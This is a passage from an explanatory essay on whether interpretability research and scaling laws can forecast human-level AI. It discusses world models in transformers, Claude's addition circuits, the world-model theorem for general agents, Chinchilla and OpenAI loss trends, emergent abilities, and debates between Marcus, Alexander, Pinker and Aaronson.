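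They then trained the network on forces in thousands of other systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when the answers came from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

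Part of this test was harder than it looks, because positions alone don't reveal the planet's mass, *m*₂. A planet much lighter than its star follows the same orbit whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by supplying two true forces from each system in the test. The network also failed their test on our solar system, which is better evidence because they rescaled each planet's forces so that its mass made no difference.

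Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar gap. They nearly always chose legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained such networks to draw the board, the networks often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They seemed to have kept the information needed to predict the next move but lost some of the rest.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from data which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this poorly, and working out the force requires accurate distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up,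 and varied how many past positions the networks could use.

With 100 past positions, probes could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well. With only two, they could read the forces almost perfectly. A standard approximation in physics explains why two positions are enough:

*x*(*t* + 1) ≈ 2*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 1) + *a*

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and *a* is the change that gravity makes in one interval. A network given two positions has to compute *a*, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

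A transformer can represent Newton's forces, but training it to predict orbits won't necessarily make it do so. The networks that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately over long periods than those that represented forces. Liu and colleagues also used their knowledge of physics when they limited the network to two positions, and someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't have that knowledge. Their probes showed that information about the forces was present in the network, but not that the network used it.

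Whether the ellipse counts as a world model depends on what the model is for. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says a world model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. An ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be next year, but not what would happen if a second star passed by. This is close to Deutsch's distinction between predicting eclipses and explaining them.

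Vafa and colleagues also tested three LLMs from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions and ten force values and had to fill in the missing values. Most of the answers were poor, but the prompt called the values "outcomes" and never mentioned force. Newton's law appeared many times in these models' training data, so the result mainly shows that they didn't recognise when to apply it.

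### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out steps, and found something between a memorised answer and a general method. For 36 + 59, some features estimate that the sum is about 92. Others use only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combines these results and answers 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of adding.

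To add 36 and 59, the model used stored sums of single digits, as most people do, rather than a stored answer to the whole problem. It used these sums in many settings. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

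But this method doesn't extend well to long numbers. The last digit determines the sum only if the estimate is within about 5 of the true value. That is easy enough for two-digit numbers, but ten-digit numbers would require an estimate within 5 of a figure in the billions. Choi would compare the method to a circuit that computes sums of a fixed length without knowing addition. The model can still add long numbers by writing out the steps, which is a different procedure.

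Claude's mistaken account of its own method matters for Deutsch's test, in which a machine has to explain how it reached a new theory. The explanation might be good physics and still not describe what the machine did. People make this mistake too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who, when choosing among identical pairs of stockings, tended to pick the pair furthest to the right but said they chose it for its quality.

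Later research suggests that models have some insight into their own workings. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of its research on the inside of networks, lists an October 2025 finding that language models can introspect on their internal states. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays the company's announcements, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If so, a model's account may be reliable about some of its reasoning but not about quick sums.

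### What competent behaviour implies about the inside

Sometimes researchers can learn what information a system has without opening it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. The chance *P* that an action in one state leads to another never changes.
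- The examiner can set goals that consist of up to *n* subgoals in order, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. A *δ* of 0.5 means that it succeeds at least half as often.

An examiner who knows only what the agent chooses can then calculate an estimate of every *P*, with an error of at most

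√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

The examiner does this by setting either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70 percent of the time. Before pulling the lever 100 times, the agent must commit to the door opening either more than *k* times or at most *k* times. A perfect agent chooses "more than" when *k* is 69 and "at most" when *k* is 70. From this switch, the examiner infers that the probability is about 70/100. With *n* = 101, the formula limits the error to 0.065 for a perfect agent and to 0.092 for one that succeeds only half as often as the best.

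An agent that meets these conditions has the world model that LeCun says machines need, even if nobody built one into it. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent doesn't need a world model. The theorem also doesn't apply to the orbit network, which only predicted positions and had no goals.

The theorem weakens the contrast between behaviour and mechanism. Block and Maudlin warned that the same behaviour could come from very different processes, but broad enough success at long tasks guarantees at least that the agent has certain information. It doesn't guarantee that the agent uses this information to think ahead, and Richens and colleagues claim only to prove that a world model exists. A vast table listing the right action for every situation and goal would also satisfy the theorem, because the proof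 considers only the agent's choices.

The real world doesn't meet the conditions either, since nobody sees all of it and it keeps changing. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment. Richens and colleagues also tested an agent in an artificial environment with 20 states. The agent failed some goals completely, but they could still recover a model of the environment that was accurate on average.

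However, the formula is less informative for rare events. If an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the formula with *n* = 101 allows even a perfect agent an error of 0.0045, more than four times that chance. An agent could therefore be very capable and still know almost nothing about rare accidents.

### Language in people and in LLMs

Experiments can also show differences in how people and LLMs process the same sentences. Lappin describes an experiment in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 when there were no pictures. When people read other text first, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale, so good sentences score lower and bad ones higher. A picture had almost no such effect on people's ratings, but it did affect the models' ratings. Lappin attributes this to people being able to ignore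 a picture when judging a sentence, whereas a model combines the two.

People also have much less working memory than a model that can look back at every word. Lappin thinks this is why LLMs beat people at matching subjects with distant verbs. People may filter out information because they can't hold it all, but models don't need to filter it.

In another study that Lappin reviews, people and five models wrote stories for sequences of film images. People's stories scored 0.50 on a measure of coherence, and the best model's scored 0.45. The human stories were also much harder for language models to predict, which Lappin thinks may be a sign of originality. Part of this difference is unavoidable, though, because models write by choosing words to which they assign a high probability. The five models included GPT-4o and Claude 4.5, so newer ones might score higher.

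Tests on impossible languages examine how models learn rather than how they process sentences. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 from scratch on nine languages and on altered versions that break the rules human languages follow. In one version they swapped the first and third words of every sentence, and in another they reversed the word order. Unlike researchers who had tested only English, they found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and altered languages about equally well, and sometimes learned the altered one more easily.

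This suggests that GPT-2 lacks whatever makes human languages alike. But swapping two words leaves most of a sentence intact, and a network with access to every position can easily undo the change. GPT-2 is also small and dates from 2019, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a current model has learned by the end of its training.

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features to process different languages. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. The proportion of features it shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model. At least in this comparison, the larger network relied more on concepts that aren't specific to one language.

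### Whether single neurons have readable roles

Lindsey and colleagues used features because they thought a typical artificial neuron did several unrelated jobs, which would make it hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computations with about as few ordinary neurons as features from sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activity into simpler parts. Using features may therefore often be unnecessary.

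Researchers found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched its verbs to their subjects. For questions like the one about Dallas, small groups of neurons handled single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and the researchers could change the answer by altering those neurons. Reading neurons directly avoids the risk that a substitute network works differently from the original, but researchers still have to work out what the neurons do together.

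### What would count as theory-based confirmation

Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition already works as theory-based confirmation of a very small ability. Anyone who knows the method can work out, without testing the network, that it should answer all 12,769 sums correctly. To confirm human-level intelligence this way, researchers would need to explain how a large model does most of its work across a wide range of tasks. They would have to show that the model relies on the procedures they had found by altering those procedures. Their account would also have to predict how well the model would do on untested tasks and where it would fail.

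Current studies are far from this. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said in 2025 that it took a few hours to understand what its method revealed, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Models now often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

Researchers can still test their accounts on a smaller scale. For example, if Claude adds by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, its wrong answers to quick sums should often be off by exactly 10 and rarely by 1. Successful predictions like this in law, planning or office work would be much stronger evidence than another explanation of an answer the model had already given.

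Even a complete account of the networks' procedures could not confirm human-level intelligence without a definition of it. If the definition is about learning, researchers also have to find out how the model acquires new procedures and how much experience it needs. Claude's unusual way of adding counts against it only where the method gives wrong answers or can't be extended.

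## Does the record of scaling support extrapolation to human level and beyond?

Researchers can't yet work out what a large language model will be able to do from the procedures inside it, so developers hope to forecast its abilities from small models, much as the Chicago physicists learned from small piles. Developers measure how well small networks predict text, fit a formula to the results, and use it to forecast the prediction error of a larger network before it is built. These forecasts have often been good, but forecasting human-level intelligence this way also requires knowing how prediction error relates to ability.

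### A formula for prediction error

The best-known formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

- *L* is the loss, the model's average surprise at the next piece of unseen text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited training text. It is above zero because nobody can be certain how someone else's sentence will continue.
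- *N* is the number of weights, and *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss that comes from having only that much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the other numbers to their measurements and got *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. Doubling the number of weights divides the size term by 2^0.34, or about 1.27, a cut of about a fifth. Halving the term takes nearly eight times as many weights, so each further halving requires adding many more weights than the last.

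The formula implied that developers had been making their networks too big and training them on too little text. DeepMind tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same amount of computation as its older and larger Gopher:

| | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
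| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla did predict text better, and it scored higher than Gopher on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI made a more ambitious forecast for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. This is probably the closest AI has come to a prediction like Fermi's in Chicago.

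### Fitted curve or theory

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is a curve fitted to data, and other curves fit the same data. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the measurements from a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got 1.82 for *E* and different values for the other constants. Chinchilla is about 0.25 above the lowest possible loss by the original fit, but only about 0.16 by the new one. The two fits predict nearly the same loss for existing models but give different estimates of how much improvement is left, which is what anyone extrapolating wants to know.

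Theorists have tried to explain why loss should follow a power law. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that a network approximates a smooth function piece by piece, as short straight lines can approximate a curve. Halving the width of the pieces cuts the error to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. If the data vary in *d* independent ways, each of *N* pieces has a width proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*), so the squared error is proportional to *N*^(−4/*d*). An exponent of 0.34 would correspond to a *d* of about 12. This explains why progress is slow on complicated data, but researchers have to estimate *d* from networks they have already trained, so they can't calculate the exponent in advance.

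In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues derived a power law by assuming instead that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, and that the *k*th most useful skill reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/*k*^(1 + *α*). If a network learns the most useful skills first, its remaining loss after learning *n* of them is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*α*. The loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill all at once. If this is right, the curve would be the same whatever the skills were, so nobody could tell from it whether the next skill was long multiplication or better rhyming.

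Each derivation gives a reason to expect the trend to continue, but only if its assumption about the data holds. Nobody has confirmed either assumption for the whole range of human text.

### OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 onwards

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its models' losses had fallen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI's many techniques are mostly ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a network to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of data. If so, the best way to understand AI's progress is to track how well models predict.

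杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports the losses and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. All the losses are for a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal data:

| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
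| Later models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| Later models | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solving one long-open mathematical problem after another |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% | New abilities that nobody yet knows how to test |

The two middle columns follow from the definition of the loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that researchers calculate the loss by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. The unit is therefore the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. For GPT-4 that is *e*^0.91 = 2.48, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens.

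Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of 6.9, but OpenAI measured GPT-3.5 on different text, so the two results can't show that GPT-3.5 predicted ordinary writing far better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, say that OpenAI took its sample from its own codebase, and computer code is much more repetitive than prose. For the same reason, OpenAI's figures can't be used in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

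Pachocki also points out, according to 杨, that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text, and that small reductions close to the limit might bring large gains in intelligence. How much progress the record shows depends heavily on that limit. If it were 0.60, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the avoidable error, but if it were zero, the same reduction would remove only about a sixth.

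More importantly, the table matches abilities to losses after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Fermi, by contrast, knew his threshold in advance. A table like OpenAI's could become a theory if someone used it to predict a specific ability that the next model would gain at a particular loss, but its last row lists no such ability.

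### Why the loss began to fall faster

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted a trend to the 13 OpenAI models on the chart, leaving out an unreleased one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times faster. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and one year at the new rate. METR has since put the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

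A scaling law alone doesn't explain this acceleration. It relates loss to the number of weights and the amount of text rather than to dates, and it implies that each doubling of either reduces loss by less than the last. OpenAI must have increased its resources much faster than before, found better ways of using them, or both.

On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the steep part of the curve is largely catching up rather than a lasting change. On this account, OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up its initial training. Around March 2026 it solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power to spare. If so, the average fall in loss from late 2022 to November 2026, roughly 0.05 a year by Cotra and Denain's two rates, would be a better guide to the future than 0.156. gw faults METR's report for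 leaving this explanation out, but doesn't claim it is certainly true.

Better training text may also have contributed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined network designs published from 2019 to 2025 with collections of text from the same years. The newer text reduced the computation needed for the same result by a factor of 12, and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Those networks were tiny by today's standards, and the proportions may not hold for large ones. But the result shows that the constants in a scaling law depend on the network design and training text, so an extrapolation based on those of 2019 would have been much too pessimistic.

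The way OpenAI measured the loss might explain part of the change. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though the blog doubts it, and that OpenAI admits the sample was small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total surprise of 900 nats. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.9 and 1.0 nats, so the second looks worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart could understate progress in the middle years and make the later acceleration look sharper.

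Techkoll reports that Anthropic's losses on its own test data also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's result is purely a measurement error. It would help most to know the amount of computation behind each model, which Raschka would like to see on the chart. A scaling law can forecast the effect of bigger training runs but not of new ideas, and the computation figures would let researchers tell how much each contributed to the fall.

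### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Pachocki's figures are for models that have finished only their initial training, known as pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that the loss is excellent for forecasting a model's strength at that stage, but that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan, who worked on the theory of scaling in 2020, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The table combines scores that 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, take from his article:

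| Model | Pretraining loss | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

Models with nearly equal losses differ by as much as 22 points, and the one with the lowest loss of the four ranks third. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over part of that period, the score of OpenAI's models on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities more than doubled.

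In 2026, prediction loss fell much faster than before. METR expected a similar jump in general ability, but neither its own capability index nor Epoch AI's shows one at that point. Three METR researchers suggest, in a note summarised by Techkoll, that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this respect for some years and then mainly in prediction, so their overall ability rose steadily.

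This explanation fits Epoch AI's finding that capabilities began improving faster around the time developers started using much more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length. One of the four measures Epoch examined showed no acceleration. It was based on programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, so models couldn't benefit as much from long trial and error.

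Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the effect for models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models that predict text equally well, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 percent as fast as they did for the best such models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, about half of recent progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss.

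Pachocki could answer that reinforcement learning only brings out what a good predictor already contains. This may well be true, since rewarding correct proofs can't teach mathematics to a very poor predictor that never writes any. 杨 reports that Pachocki accepts that training models to reason can greatly improve their performance without lowering the loss. But then a forecast of ability needs a second law for how much reinforcement learning can extract from a given predictor, so the loss alone can't serve as AI's *k*.

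### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't show which tasks a model could do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models got almost nothing right and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on a set of short sums until they reached about 13 billion weights. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and said nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

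Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has ten digits, that a model gets each digit right with the same probability, and that the examiner gives credit only if all ten are right:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Loss per digit | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
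| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The model gets steadily better at getting individual digits right, but its score on complete answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises rapidly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, several jumps turned into smooth curves.

This makes emergence less mysterious, but people who need a sum usually need the whole answer to be right. Still, a failing model may be closer to success than it looks, and researchers can sometimes detect this. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss and its success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The success-rate forecast worked because the smaller models already solved some of those problems some of the time, which gave OpenAI a trend to extend.

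Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 percent and a wrong one 1 percent, while a larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but picks the wrong one. To forecast the score, researchers would need to know how the probability of every wrong option changes with size, which a scaling law for the loss doesn't cover.

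Researchers can forecast an ability that smaller models already have to some extent, at least on some tests. But human-level intelligence may also require abilities that every present model lacks entirely, such as storing new long-term memories. Researchers have no partial success from which to extrapolate those abilities.

### People are worse at predicting text

Measuring how well people predict text might show where human level falls on the scale of loss. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tried this in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). In one experiment, people guessed the next token in passages from the web and were right less than a third of the time. In a second, people judged which of two tokens was more likely, which let the researchers estimate human perplexity. Even a small version of GPT-3 beat people in both experiments.

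Nobody thought this small model was as intelligent as a person. Machines had passed people at the task they were trained for while remaining far behind at nearly everything else. Forecasters therefore can't use the human score on next-token prediction as the threshold for human-level intelligence, and no other experiment has supplied one.

Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page gives a very large number followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts them from the large number has to factor it, which is far harder. Training on human text therefore doesn't limit a model to human level. It doesn't guarantee that a model will reach that level either, because learning to factor large numbers, like learning long multiplication,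 would barely lower the average loss.

### Alexander and Marcus on GPT-4

The best-known argument about extrapolating ability took place in 2022, before GPT-4. Gary Marcus had tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 with short stories that required common sense. In one, a lawyer due in court has a stained suit and a clean bathing suit, and GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit. Marcus took such mistakes as a sign that the models didn't understand the world and that more data wouldn't change this. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten that each new model no longer made most of the mistakes Marcus had found in the one before.

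Alexander asked readers to imagine a test of every kind of reasoning problem, on which GPT-2 gets 20 percent and GPT-3 gets 40. Marcus had named no type of problem that later models would never solve, so Alexander asked why their scores should stop short of 100. Scores could still level off at 60 or 90 percent, and Alexander put the chance that scaling works as he described at close to 50-50. He argued that GPT-3's failures couldn't refute the idea. He guessed that the model was a thousand times smaller than a brain, though he called the guess irresponsible. GPT-3 had still scored 63 percent on Marcus's questions, compared with 73 percent for a five-year-old Alexander knew.

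Marcus offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and his colleague Ernest Davis would find many failures in reasoning about objects, time and causes. Alexander declined because he expected the same. Users quickly found such failures when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but these were not evidence for either view, because Marcus and Alexander had both predicted them.

Alexander's own predictions were easier to get wrong:

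- He gave a 97 percent chance that by 2030 there would be a language model that Marcus admitted was significantly better. This has clearly happened.
- He gave a 66 percent chance that by 2030 a model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old. Models have come much closer, but the AI that ran a shop into debt suggests that they aren't there yet.
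- He gave a 90 percent chance that the first system most people accept as AGI would descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3, and a 66 percent chance that it would also do without the deliberately added symbolic machinery that Marcus favours. GPT-6 Astra is such a descendant, but most people don't yet agree that it or any other system is AGI.
- He gave only a 40 percent chance that no further major change of method would be needed. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on a large scale, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as one.

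Alexander was right that the mistakes of 2022 were a poor guide to the models of 2026. But much of the improvement up to 2025 came while loss stayed nearly constant, so those years are poor evidence that enlarging GPT-3 would have been enough. Marcus was wrong to treat those mistakes as evidence of a dead end, but he has a better case that developers had to do more than add data.

Predictions have also failed in the other direction. Alexander recalls that in 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter expected any program able to beat the best chess players to be intelligent enough to get bored with chess and prefer poetry. Deep Blue showed that chess required much less general intelligence than he had assumed.

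### Pinker and Aaronson on going beyond people

That same summer, the psychologist Steven Pinker debated scaling with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. Pinker distinguished whether networks think as people do from whether scaling them up is a good way to build better AI. Later models did far more than sceptics of scaling expected, but this hasn't settled whether they think as people do. Claude's odd way of adding 36 and 59 is one reason to keep the two questions separate.

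Pinker also doubted that it makes sense to speak of an intelligence far above ours, as though intelligence were a substance that a machine could have in any amount. Aaronson answered with an example that does not depend on that assumption. If engineers could simulate Albert Einstein's brain, they could run it a thousand times faster, and nobody would deny that the result exceeded human intelligence in an important sense. A human-level program would have a similar advantage, because its owners could run many copies at once. On this argument, predicting that machines will reach human level still requires extrapolating the loss, but predicting that they will then exceed it requires no further extrapolation.

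Speed helps less where knowledge comes from slow experiments. Even a thousand brilliant researchers couldn't finish a five-year drug trial in a day, for example. Pinker made this objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality, not by running an algorithm faster.

AI research itself may be less limited in this way, which is one reason some forecasters expect rapid progress beyond human level. In a September 2026 essay, reported in 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, Pachocki strongly expected the current pace to continue until AI systems improve their own successors with little human help. He based this on OpenAI's internal results, which outsiders can't examine. He also admitted that nobody has a satisfying theory of how intelligence generalises, so his forecast lacks the kind of theory that Fermi had.

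Even here, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster would have to wait for experiments. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to gw. Small runs take much less time, so the speed of such progress would depend partly on how well researchers can use them to predict the abilities of large models. So far, researchers can predict the loss of large models much more reliably than their abilities.
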